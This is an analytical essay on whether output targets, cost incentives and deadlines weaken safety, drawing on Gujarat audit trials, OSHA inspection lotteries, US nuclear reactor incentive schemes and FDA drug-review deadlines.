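The Indian state of Gujarat requires its more polluting factories to commission a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures the factory's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different arrangement at 473 factories.

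The existing audits were largely worthless. When the researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places, 59% of the engineers' readings for soot and dust were above the legal limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. The auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the engineers found only 19% there. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were presumably selling passing results without taking all the measurements.

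The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a scheme with four changes:

- The researchers chose the auditor at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

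Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely than the engineers' readings to show a plant within the legal limit. The new scheme reduced this gap by 23 points (standard error 4 points). Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. False reporting did not stop, however. Under the new scheme, auditors reported soot and dust levels just below the limit at 39% of plants, while the engineers found such levels at 14%.

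About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution at the plants in the new scheme had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which Duflo and colleagues think happened because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the trial, the regulator had punished about one plant in ten by cutting off its water or electricity. Better audits might have achieved little if the regulator had never acted on them.

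The trial tested all four changes together, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for instance, an auditor could accept both the higher fee and a bribe. The survey covered the same pollutants as the audits, so it could not show whether plants had switched to pollutants that neither measured.

### Sending inspectors at random

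Unlike Gujarat's auditors, government safety inspectors have the power to punish, but it is hard to tell whether they prevent injuries. Agencies tend to send inspectors to dangerous workplaces, often after an accident, so inspected firms can look worse than others even if inspections help. Injuries may also fall after an unusually bad year even if no inspector visits. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

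California's workplace safety agency chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection by lottery. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 workplaces picked this way with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not picked. Injuries and the cost of compensating injured workers fell after inspections. Levine (2012) told the US Congress that the study had also found no damage to sales, credit ratings, employment, wages or firms' survival. A sample of this size could miss a small loss, but the result does not support the idea that these firms could become safer only by producing less.

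The same three researchers then studied a lottery for inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration ran among 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. These were among the most hazardous workplaces in the country outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that workplaces picked by the lottery had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three years. The researchers had chosen this measure in advance. If inspections did nothing, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which just misses the usual 5% standard.

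The true effect of an inspection is probably larger than 3%. Inspectors reached only about 80% of the workplaces the lottery picked, and within three years they had also visited 24% of those it had not picked. Adjusting for the missed visits alone gives a 4% reduction, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% reduction, or 2.4 serious injuries per inspection over five years. The two estimates cover different periods, and the lower one follows the plan set in advance, so it is safer to assume the effect lies between them. Even at the lower figure, inspections cost the agency about $3,400 each and prevented one injury for every $4,250 it spent, not counting what employers spent on improvements.

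Johnson and colleagues also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. An agency with a target for the number of visits would have little reason to look for those workplaces, especially if they took longer to inspect.

These results are relevant to the separate-rules defence because the same safety rules applied to every workplace in the lotteries, inspected or not, yet inspections seem to have reduced injuries. The rules' effect therefore seems to have depended partly on inspections, and a government that cut inspections to save money would probably lose some of that effect. But none of these trials gave firms a new output target and then varied the inspections, so they do not show how much of the harm from such a target inspections could prevent.

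### Rare accidents and slow harm

Defects, emissions and injuries are common enough to count, but disasters are so rare that a similar trial for them would have to be enormous. For example, a type of plant might have one major accident in every 1,000 years of operation, and a reform might halve this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 47,000 plant-years with the reform and as many without it. The 473 plants in Gujarat would take about 200 years to supply both sets. Even the federal inspection trial, which followed 13,251 workplaces for four years, covered only about 53,000 workplace-years.

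Common injuries can indicate the risk of rare disasters only if the two have the same causes. Falls and strained backs have little to do with whether a chemical plant's pressure valves work. An inspector who gets a company to fit handrails and machine guards may reduce its injuries substantially without making an explosion any less likely.

The bonus in the Chinese factories also lasted only one working day, and the mistakes appeared in the same hour as the extra output. The experiment therefore could not measure harm that develops more slowly, such as the effects of postponed maintenance.

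## Power plants and electricity networks under output and cost incentives

In the 1980s, many American states rewarded or penalised electricity companies, for years at a time, according to how much power their nuclear reactors produced. The states left safety to a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and so relied on the separate-rules defence.

Most of these schemes measured output by *capacity factor*, which is the electricity a reactor produces over a period divided by what it would have produced at full power throughout. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that averages 700 megawatts over a year has a capacity factor of 70%. No reactor can stay at 100% for long, because it has to shut down for refuelling and repairs.

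When a reactor stopped, its owner had to replace the power from more expensive sources and normally passed the extra cost on to customers. State regulators could refuse to allow this if they judged the company had been imprudent, but they reviewed each case after the event, and companies could not predict the outcome. Under a formula fixed in advance, a company knew what poor performance would cost it.

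In *Incentive Regulation of Nuclear Power Plants by State Regulators*, a survey for the NRC, Martin, Baker and Olson (1991) found 21 incentive programmes covering 60 reactors in 16 states. Eleven used a formula to tie a reward or penalty to nuclear performance. In the other ten, regulators either used performance figures as a guide when reviewing a company's costs or rewarded general efficiency, such as low total fuel costs.

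### What the formulas paid for

Arkansas introduced its scheme in 1980. At first, the company paid the full cost of replacement power for each 30 consecutive days that a reactor was shut down for reasons other than refuelling. It paid penalties every year from 1980 to 1987, totalling about $130 million, then earned rewards of less than $0.5 million in each of the next two years. According to Martin and colleagues, the company weighed its operating decisions carefully so that the financial incentives would not obscure safety concerns. The company was evidently aware of the pressure, whether or not it changed any decision.

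In 1983 the state relaxed the rule. A company whose reactor missed its target bore the full cost of replacement power for the first 30 days of such outages in any 12 months, but only 10% of the cost after that. Managers then had much less reason to rush long repairs, but as much reason as before to avoid short ones.

The most elaborate formula was the one for Boston Edison's Pilgrim reactor in Massachusetts. It came out of a legal settlement in November 1989, after a 33-month outage, and it paid for safety as well as output. One part used the NRC's safety ratings, known as the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, in which a lower score is better. Another part used five indicators: safety system failures, safety system activations, automatic emergency shutdowns, workers' total radiation exposure and the maintenance backlog.

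| Yearly measure | Penalty | No reward or penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | $1m per point below 60%, up to $30m | 60% to 76% | $1m per point above 76%, up to $15m |
| Five indicators | Up to $600,000 each | Around the industry average or median | Up to $300,000 each |
| NRC safety rating | $500,000 per tenth of a point above 1.8, up to $6m | 1.6 to 1.8 | $500,000 per tenth of a point below 1.6, up to $3m |

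If Pilgrim had a capacity factor of 80%, a safety rating of 1.9, the full reward on one indicator and the full penalty on another, Boston Edison would receive a net reward of $3.2 million. It would gain $4 million for output and $0.3 million for the first indicator, and lose $0.5 million for the safety rating and $0.6 million for the second indicator.

Pilgrim's plan measured safety, but the company could offset a worse safety score by producing more power. One day at full power adds 1/365 of a year's output, or 0.27 points of capacity factor, so each extra day was worth about $274,000 once the capacity factor passed 76%. If the safety rating worsened from 1.8 to 2.1, the company would lose $1.5 million, which it could earn back with five and a half more days at full power. The safety measures made up 23% of both the largest possible reward and the largest possible penalty. The plan set no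 minimum safety standard, so the only one that applied was the one the NRC enforced separately.

The formula had little financial effect at first. Boston Edison expected a capacity factor of 71% in the first year, and its latest safety rating was 1.7, so both fell in the range with no reward or penalty. By August 1990 it had earned $200,000, for low radiation exposure. The settlement also guaranteed the company a basic increase of $20 million in 1990, so its revenue could fall by at most $19 million or rise by at most $39.5 million.

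### How a target could delay a shutdown

The NRC worried that companies would hurry work, take short cuts or put off a shutdown to meet a target. The commissioners approved a draft policy statement for public comment, although their chairman thought it unnecessary at the time (Chilk 1990, *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities*). NRC staff proposed a final version in May 1991 (Taylor 1991, *Final Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation*). The NRC published the policy that July and still listed it in *Commission Policy Statements* in June 2026.

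One concern was the *sharp threshold*, a point at which a small change in measured performance causes a large change in reward or penalty. Suppose a reactor is heading for a capacity factor of 70.2%, and its owner will lose $10 million if it misses its 70% target. An engineer then finds a valve that needs a two-day shutdown to repair. Two days is about 0.5 points over a year, so the shutdown would cost the owner the whole $10 million. At Pilgrim's rate of $1 million a point, it would cost about $0.5 million. The repair is equally necessary in both cases, but the sharp threshold gives the owner a much stronger reason to delay it until the year ends.

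The staff recommended a reasonably broad *null zone*, a range of performance in which no reward or penalty applies. A manager whose reactor is well inside the zone can order a short shutdown without losing money under the scheme. Taylor warned against sharp thresholds at the edges of the zone too. Pilgrim's formula avoided them by starting penalties and rewards at zero and increasing them gradually.

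Figures from California suggest that the edges of a null zone can matter. Regulators penalised Southern California Edison when a reactor's capacity factor over a fuel cycle of about 18 months fell below 55%, and rewarded it at two of its reactors when the capacity factor exceeded 80%. Of the 12 completed cycles that Martin and colleagues list for the company's reactors, five ended between 55% and 57%, one ended at 54.6%, and two ended just above 80%. This looks like the bunching around a target that Bevan and Hood describe.

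This is weak evidence of unsafe operation. Twelve cycles are few, and a company can reach a threshold through good maintenance as well as by postponing repairs. The company's San Onofre plant was said not to tailor its operations to the target, and the cycle that ended with a capacity factor of 54.6% gives some support to this claim. The company had kept that reactor running at reduced power to meet summer demand, which lowered its capacity factor and led to a penalty, part of which the scheme forgave.

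The other concern was measuring over short periods. Florida, for example, set new targets every six months, while Georgia planned to measure over three years. Suppose a repair would take a reactor out of service for five days. Without it, there is a one-in-three chance of a 30-day breakdown in the next two years, so the expected loss is ten days. Only a quarter of that loss, or 2.5 days, falls within the next six months. A manager would therefore do better to skip the repair if judged on those six months, but to make it if judged on three years.

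Short measurement periods are most dangerous when managers expect to leave soon, or when a sharp threshold makes a single period's result unusually valuable. They also make results noisier. Pilgrim's capacity factor was 99.4% in January 1990 and 5.4% in April, so a monthly target would have produced a large reward for January and a large penalty for April.

The staff suggested a rolling average over three or four years. Each year's output then counts in several successive results, so a manager has less to gain by squeezing in a few extra days before the end of a year. An official at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) agreed that long-term measurement seemed a good way to keep economic and safety goals from conflicting. The 1990 draft had already warned of sharp thresholds and short periods, but only the staff's final version advised using broad null zones and rolling averages.

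### Why the NRC did not want its ratings used

The NRC objected to paying companies according to its safety ratings. The ratings helped its inspectors decide which plants and problems needed most attention, but they were judgements rather than exact measurements and did not cover every important aspect of safety. Taylor expected companies that were paid by the score to look for quick ways to improve it and to neglect the underlying faults.

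Tying payments to the rating could also make the rating less accurate. Plant staff told inspectors about problems that routine inspections might have missed. Martin and colleagues report that the NRC feared staff would stop doing so if a frank conversation could cost their employer $500,000. The same difficulty arises with near misses, but here the safety regulator would lose information it was already getting. The NRC also objected that a large penalty for barely satisfactory performance could take money away from a plant that needed to improve.

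MASSPIRG, a public interest group that had helped negotiate the Pilgrim settlement, defended its choice of indicators, saying it had worked with expert consultants to find measures that matched Pilgrim's recurring problems, encouraged timely maintenance and gave early warning of trouble. The argument has some force for the five indicators, since automatic shutdowns are hard to hide and a plant with a long maintenance backlog probably needs to reduce it. It is less persuasive for the ratings, which depended on what people chose to tell inspectors.

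### How much harm the NRC expected

In the staff's final version, Taylor said the schemes were believed to have little influence on reactor safety at the time. But Martin and colleagues note that the NRC had not analyzed the schemes' effects on safety in detail. The NRC was confident largely because every reactor still had to obey federal safety rules and admit federal inspectors. Most companies surveyed also said that performance standards had not appreciably affected how they managed their reactors, though many of the standards had not been in force for long.

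NRC staff examined the possible financial effects of nine schemes that worried them. They concluded that under one scheme, safety at the reactors would gradually become a lower priority as the owner ran into financial trouble. They expected inspectors to notice the decline before serious problems developed, which is a practical form of the separate-rules defence.

The state commissions were less worried. Fourteen commented on the draft, and most maintained that rational incentive schemes did not harm reactor operation. Many said they did not use the features the NRC disliked. New York's commission, for instance, used a sliding scale and neither rewarded nor penalized a company close to the industry average. The National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners (1990), which represented the state regulators, supported the draft's general aims but saw "no obvious or necessary incompatibility"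 between economic efficiency and safe operation.

Many companies took the opposite view and wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes unless there was evidence that they promoted safety. Their trade association, the Edison Electric Institute (1990), insisted that its members would follow the strictest safety standards with or without incentives, but still wanted the NRC to assess the possible consequences. The companies had a financial interest in this position because the schemes could cost them money.

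Egan (1990), a lawyer and former reactor engineer, made a more specific objection. Every reactor has limits on the heat its fuel may produce, and it generates the most power by running continuously at those limits. Engineers are trained to approach the limits cautiously and only when conditions allow. Egan argued that a target for capacity factor pushes engineers to return to full power as fast as the rules permit after a shutdown, and then to stay as close to the limits as they can.

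State regulators had answered that engineers had to obey the limits anyway. Egan compared this to encouraging motorists to drive at the speed limit whatever the weather, with one police force fining them for going slower and another for going faster. He offered no data on how often reactors had run close to their limits. The NRC did not adopt his proposal to rule out targets for capacity factor.

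### When more output means fewer emergencies

Preventing breakdowns can improve both output and safety. An unexpected shutdown costs the owner money, tests the operators and safety systems, and has a small chance of starting a serious accident. A plant that replaces worn parts before they fail will have fewer such shutdowns. In the economic models' terms, output and safety are then complements.

From July 1988, Pacific Gas and Electric received a set price for each unit of electricity produced by Diablo Canyon, its two-reactor nuclear plant in California, and could not recover its costs separately. The arrangement was to last 28 years, and the company took the risk of equipment failures and long outages. If it skimped on maintenance, it would therefore probably pay for the resulting breakdowns itself.

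Martin and colleagues report that spending on operation and maintenance rose by 20–25% after the change and that preventive maintenance became a high priority. Capacity factors in the latest fuel cycles were 82% and 81%, compared with 66–72% in earlier ones. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if output incentives simply weakened safety. But the spending account comes from the company, which wanted to keep the arrangement, and higher maintenance spending does not prove that a plant is safer. The settlement also created an independent safety committee, so price was not the only thing that changed.

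A plant can still maintain its output while its safety declines. Emergency pumps and backup generators produce no electricity for sale, and a fault in one of them does not by itself stop the reactor. An owner who cared only about output might repair the main turbine promptly and the backup generator later. Safety rules reduce this temptation when they require a reactor to shut down while important safety equipment is out of order, because neglecting the generator then reduces output too. With good enforcement, maintaining safety equipment can therefore support output instead of competing with it.

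### Reactors sold to independent producers

In the late 1990s, many US states opened electricity generation to competition. Utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers, which earned the market price for their power. At an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $720,000 of revenue each day it is shut down. The new owners also kept any savings on costs, so they had strong incentives to keep the reactors running and to spend less.

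In its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation of the Electric Utility Industry* (1997), the NRC expressed concern about how deregulation might affect safety. In a later notice, it cited evidence from the United States and abroad that well-run, efficient plants were also the safest, but warned that excessive cost-cutting for short-term gain could harm safety in the longer term. The two statements are compatible because a well-run plant can be both efficient and safe, yet a sudden budget cut can still make it more dangerous.

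Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, estimated the effect of the sales using *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same years at the reactors they kept. In a hypothetical case where unplanned events fell from 2.0 to 1.0 a year at sold reactors and from 2.0 to 1.5 at the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 0.5 a year. The comparison removes any fixed difference between the two groups and any improvement common to the whole industry. The estimate is wrong if the sold reactors would have improved faster than the others even without the sales.

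Serious accidents are too rare to compare, so Hausman used measures such as fires and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that safety improved after the reactors were sold, and they also produced more electricity. This is evidence against the fear that owners who profit from every extra day of output will let safety decline.

Some of the available measures are hard to interpret because they are linked to output. Unplanned shutdowns may become rarer because a plant has better equipment or because its operators are more reluctant to stop it. Workers receive much of their radiation dose during maintenance outages, so a lower dose might mean that crews worked more efficiently or that they did less maintenance. Automatic shutdowns are more informative than manual ones because operators do not decide when they happen.

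A sale brought new managers as well as a change in the price of power. These managers often ran several reactors and could apply lessons from one to another, so an improvement after a sale might have come from better management that would have helped under the old rules too. The NRC continued to inspect both groups, so Hausman's study shows only what happens when stronger incentives for output are combined with an active safety regulator.

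This evidence cannot show how often the rarest accidents occur. If fifty sold reactors each ran for ten years without a serious accident, the 3/*n* rule would exclude only rates above about 0.6% per reactor-year, and a far lower rate could still be unacceptable.

### Cost incentives and the length of power cuts

Companies that run local power lines face a different incentive. Customers pay for the network even when it has a fault, so a company loses little revenue when a storm brings down a line. Under *incentive regulation*, a regulator typically fixes the company's prices for several years and lets it keep some or all of what it saves. Unlike the owner of an independent reactor, a network company can then gain by cutting costs even if service gets worse.

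*Incentive Regulation, Service Quality, and Standards in U.S. Electricity Distribution* (Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka, 2010) compared 78 large American utilities between 1993 and 1999. Some of the utilities were under incentive regulation, and some regulators had added explicit service-quality standards. The study looked separately at how often customers lost power and for how long.

Incentive regulation was associated with significantly longer power cuts, but not necessarily with more frequent ones. A plausible explanation is that companies saved money on repair crews, since a smaller crew takes longer to restore power but does not cause more lines to fail. Where regulators had set explicit quality standards, the standards offset the increase in duration. Regulators could keep the cost incentive as long as they also measured what customers might lose and set a requirement for it.

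Regulators chose which companies to put under the schemes, so this comparison is not an experiment. A regulator that adds quality standards may also watch its companies more closely in other ways, which could account for part of the effect. Still, the pattern fits the multitask model well, because cost incentives made an aspect of service worse where there were no explicit requirements for it, and such requirements protected it.

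Explicit standards worked here partly because power cuts are frequent and customers notice them, so a company cannot easily hide them. A long power cut can endanger people who depend on medical equipment, but a very reliable network can still be dangerous. In dry, windy weather, for example, keeping power lines live avoids a power cut but increases the risk that a fallen line will start a fire. A regulator that penalised every minute without power, with no exception for safety shutdowns, would give a company a reason to take that risk.

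## Deadlines set for the regulator in drug approval and reactor licensing

The state schemes set output targets for reactor owners but not for the NRC. American drug approval is the best-studied case of deadlines for a safety regulator, because Congress introduced the deadlines on a known date and later changed them, and the regulator has judged hundreds of drugs under them.

### Fees in return for deadlines

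A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) reports that from the 1970s to the 1990s, critics complained less about the drugs the FDA rejected than about how long it took to approve the others. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would decide on nine in ten applications by a deadline. The deadline was six months for "priority" drugs, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for standard ones. In 1997 Congress cut the standard deadline to ten months.

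No law required the FDA to meet the deadline for any particular drug. But its power to collect fees expired every few years, and Congress tied renewal to its record on deadlines, KFF Health News reported in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. In 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on reviewing new drugs. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who led the main studies, told Harvard Magazine in *Prescription for Error?* that missing a single deadline hurt the agency's reputation more than its finances, because investors, analysts and patient groups would criticise it.

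The targets covered the time from application to decision, but not safety after approval, such as how many drugs the FDA later had to withdraw or label with a black-box warning, its most serious kind. A decision made after the deadline did not count towards the yearly goal, however late it was, so the FDA had a much stronger reason to finish in month twelve than in month thirteen.

An agency hurrying to meet a deadline tends not to reject every drug it is unsure about, even though a rejection would meet the deadline as well as an approval. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, suggest that this is because officials and the press treat approvals as the agency's output, and because companies and patients protest at once about a rejection while nobody observes the harm it prevented.

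### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) examines when the FDA approved new drugs between 1950 and 2004. After the 1992 law, the agency was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before the deadline as at any other time in the review, and 2.7 times as likely as in the two months after. Approvals did not cluster this way before 1992.

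The 2012 follow-up covered 1,034 drugs approved up to 2008. For standard drugs, it estimated the chance of approval in each month of the review, among drugs still waiting, relative to drugs submitted before there were deadlines:

| Month of review | Under the 12-month deadline | Under the 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 times | 7.8 times |
| 12 | 11.7 times | 3.8 times |
| 14 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |

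The peak moved from month twelve to month ten when Congress moved the deadline. The deadline seems to be the only plausible cause, although the fall after month ten was too small to be statistically significant.

The 2008 study compared the safety records of 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those of 216 drugs that it approved at other times, all between 1993 and 2004. Fourteen of the drugs approved near a deadline (14%) were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, compared with seven of the others (3%). The *odds ratio*, which is the odds of a problem in the first group divided by the odds in the second, was 5.5 for withdrawals (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 for black-box warnings (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 20.5).

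These intervals are wide because so few drugs had problems. The uncertainty in the logarithm of an odds ratio depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts in the comparison. For both outcomes together, this sum is 1/14 + 1/83 + 1/7 + 1/209, or about 0.23, and the 21 drugs with problems contribute 93% of it. Splitting those 21 into withdrawals and warnings makes each estimate even less certain. It also means that moving a few drugs from one group to the other can change the result considerably, and much of the later dispute was about a few such drugs.

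### The dispute over the data

The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures. Douglas Throckmorton, one of its deputy directors, objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, as Fierce Pharma reported in *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In the study, fewer than a third were approved then. Part of the gap may come from how each side measured review time. Carpenter and colleagues measured it from a company's first application, so a drug that the FDA sent back and approved a year later would count as approved "at another time", even if its second review also had a deadline.

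Three FDA staff set out the agency's objections in a letter to the journal. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but replied that the FDA had also missed many, and he published his data with a 151-page memo. KFF Health News reported the corrected rates in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The counts of drugs with problems in the second row below are calculated from rounded percentages, and the odds ratios are calculated from the counts without adjusting for differences between the drugs.

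| | Problems among drugs approved near the deadline | Problems among other drugs | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 of 97 (14%) | 7 of 216 (3%) | 5.0 (2.0 to 12.9) |
| Corrected | about 13 of 88 (15%) | about 11 of 226 (5%) | 3.4 (1.5 to 7.9) |

The corrections reduced the estimate by about a third but did not remove the difference.

The 2012 study used 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, priority status and how many drugs already treated the condition. For drugs approved near the deadline, the odds ratio was 6.92 for withdrawals and 3.27 for black-box warnings. The published standard errors imply confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings, so the estimate for withdrawals was no more precise than it had been four years earlier. These drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts.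 Companies discontinued particular doses of them somewhat more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

FDA economists disagreed again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear data errors. With cleaned data and other control variables, they found that the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. In *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017), Schick, Miller and colleagues then used the FDA's internal records of more than 200 drugs, of which 11 were later withdrawn and 30 received warnings. According to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff, how close a drug's approval came to the deadline predicted neither outcome.

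That second result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of 200 drugs were approved near the deadline and 30 of the 200 later received a warning, a study of this size would fail to detect an odds ratio as large as Carpenter's 3.27 about one time in four, and a ratio of 1.9 about two times in three. The FDA economists also had an interest in defending their agency, as Carpenter did in defending his study.

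*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), by another group of researchers, reported a result closer to Carpenter's. It covers 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third had a later safety event, which gives far more events to analyze, although the study's definition of an event was broader than withdrawals and black-box warnings. Events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the deadline (95% interval 1.19 to 3.05). Together, the studies make some association more likely than none, but a rough doubling is more plausible than the fivefold figure reported in the news in 2008.

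### Whether harder cases end near the deadline

Drugs approved near the deadline could have more safety problems even if haste does no harm, because reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until time runs out. The 2017 study of 222 products gives this explanation some support. Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest (a rate ratio of 0.46). Faster review is very unlikely to have made them safer, so reviewers were probably quick with the drugs they doubted least.

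Carpenter and his co-authors anticipated the objection in 2008. They found that drugs approved just before the deadline were no more likely than others to be the first of their class, to treat conditions that often put people in hospital, or to have gone to an outside advisory committee. The first two comparisons are useful, but neither shows how ambiguous a drug's trial results were. The third is hard to interpret because an agency short of time may skip the committee, and the 2012 study found signs of this. Drugs reviewed under the deadline system went to advisory committees less often than drugs reviewed before it. Those approved near a deadline may have gone less often still, but only one of two statistical models showed this clearly.

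The 2012 paper suggests that the damage may happen at the end of a review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label, which tells doctors the dose, the warnings and who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors thought the deadlines encouraged a rush to finalise labels. If so, the FDA approves much the same drugs as it would have with more time, but gives doctors worse instructions for using them.

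Reviewers have no formal target for the end of the calendar year, yet Cohen and colleagues found that in data from the United States, Europe and Asia, the average December had more than twice as many approvals as any other month. Approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but neither holiday had this effect where people do not celebrate it. The timing of a holiday is unrelated to how dangerous a drug is, so these surges look like reviewers finishing pending work before a holiday or the end of the year.

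Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of side effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, in both American and European data. The December drugs were no more novel in their chemistry or biological target. American drugs whose review should have ended in December had no more reports than others, so companies had not timed risky applications to fall due at the end of the year. There were also more reports in years when a larger share of approvals fell in December.

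This makes the harder-cases explanation less convincing as a full account, but reviewers still choose which files to finish before a holiday, and that choice could depend on something the data do not record. Reports of side effects are also a rough measure. Each report records a suspicion rather than a proven cause, and the number of reports rises with the number of people taking a drug, although the American results held up after adjustment for market size. Case difficulty and rushing probably each explain part of the association near formal deadlines, but no study has yet measured how much each contributes.

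### Earlier access and later harm

A slow review also harms patients if they die waiting for a drug that works. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. Some of that reduction came from the reviewers paid for by the fees, so an agency with the same money and no deadlines might have achieved part of it.

The benefit of a longer review depends heavily on the drug. Suppose that two more months of review would cut the chance of a serious safety problem from 15% to 5%, which assumes that haste explains all of the corrected difference. For a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year, a two-month delay would lead to about 167 deaths. The delay would save lives overall only if a serious problem would kill more than about 1,670 people on average. For a drug that saves 50 lives a year beyond what existing treatments save, that threshold is about 83. A single deadline for all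 standard drugs cannot account for this difference, although the shorter deadline for priority drugs partly does.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall. Cohen and colleagues, who also leave that question open, estimate that the December surge causes between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. The lower figure comes from multiplying 77 December approvals a year, 1,200 side-effect reports per drug, a 20% excess and the 7.6% share of reports that involve a death. It assumes that the drug caused each of those deaths, so it is at best a rough guide.

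They add that if regulators are too cautious, the sensible response is to relax the standard for every drug, not just those under review in late December. The same applies to formal deadlines. They propose limiting approvals in any month to twice the average of the previous eleven, and taking a second look in January at drugs approved in the December rush. Carpenter wanted Congress to rely less on deadlines and more on hiring staff. The FDA loosened its practice slightly in early 2008, when the official in charge of new drug reviews authorised managers to miss a deadline if they had to.

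### Drug reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which gives selected companies a target of one to two months for a decision after a final application, instead of the usual ten to twelve. The FDA selects drugs that serve national priorities, such as responding to a public health crisis or bringing drug manufacturing to the United States. Other drugs keep the ordinary user-fee deadlines under an agreement that runs to September 2027.

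Two features of the voucher should reduce the danger. Companies have to send in the draft label and the manufacturing data at least 60 days before the rest of the application, so reviewers need not leave the label until the last week. The FDA can also extend a review if the data are insufficient or the main trial results are ambiguous, which makes the deadline less rigid, provided that managers feel free to use the extension. But the announcement set a target for speed and none for safety after approval. The good record of products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days is little reassurance here, because the reviewers chose to finish those reviews quickly.

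It is too early to say whether drugs approved with vouchers are less safe, because the voucher programme was only 16 months old in October 2026 and safety actions can come years after approval. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020 under an older programme, which lets the FDA approve drugs for serious diseases on early signs of benefit. Of these, 36 later needed some safety action, and for half of those 36 the first action came more than 2.2 years after approval. Another obstacle is that researchers would need about 140 drugs approved with vouchers, and as many without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious problems from 5% to 15%.

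### A fixed clock for reactor licences

The NRC, which in 1991 had warned state regulators about targets that could delay a reactor shutdown, received deadlines of its own in 2025. On 23 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It requires the NRC to reach a final decision within 18 months on any application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on any application to keep an existing one running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only if the applicant is at fault. The order gave the NRC nine months to propose the necessary rules and until November 2026 to complete them.

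The order sets deadlines but no numerical target for safety. The law still requires the NRC to find that a reactor gives the public adequate protection, which in principle sets a minimum level of safety. But the people who decide whether a design meets that minimum now have a deadline for deciding.

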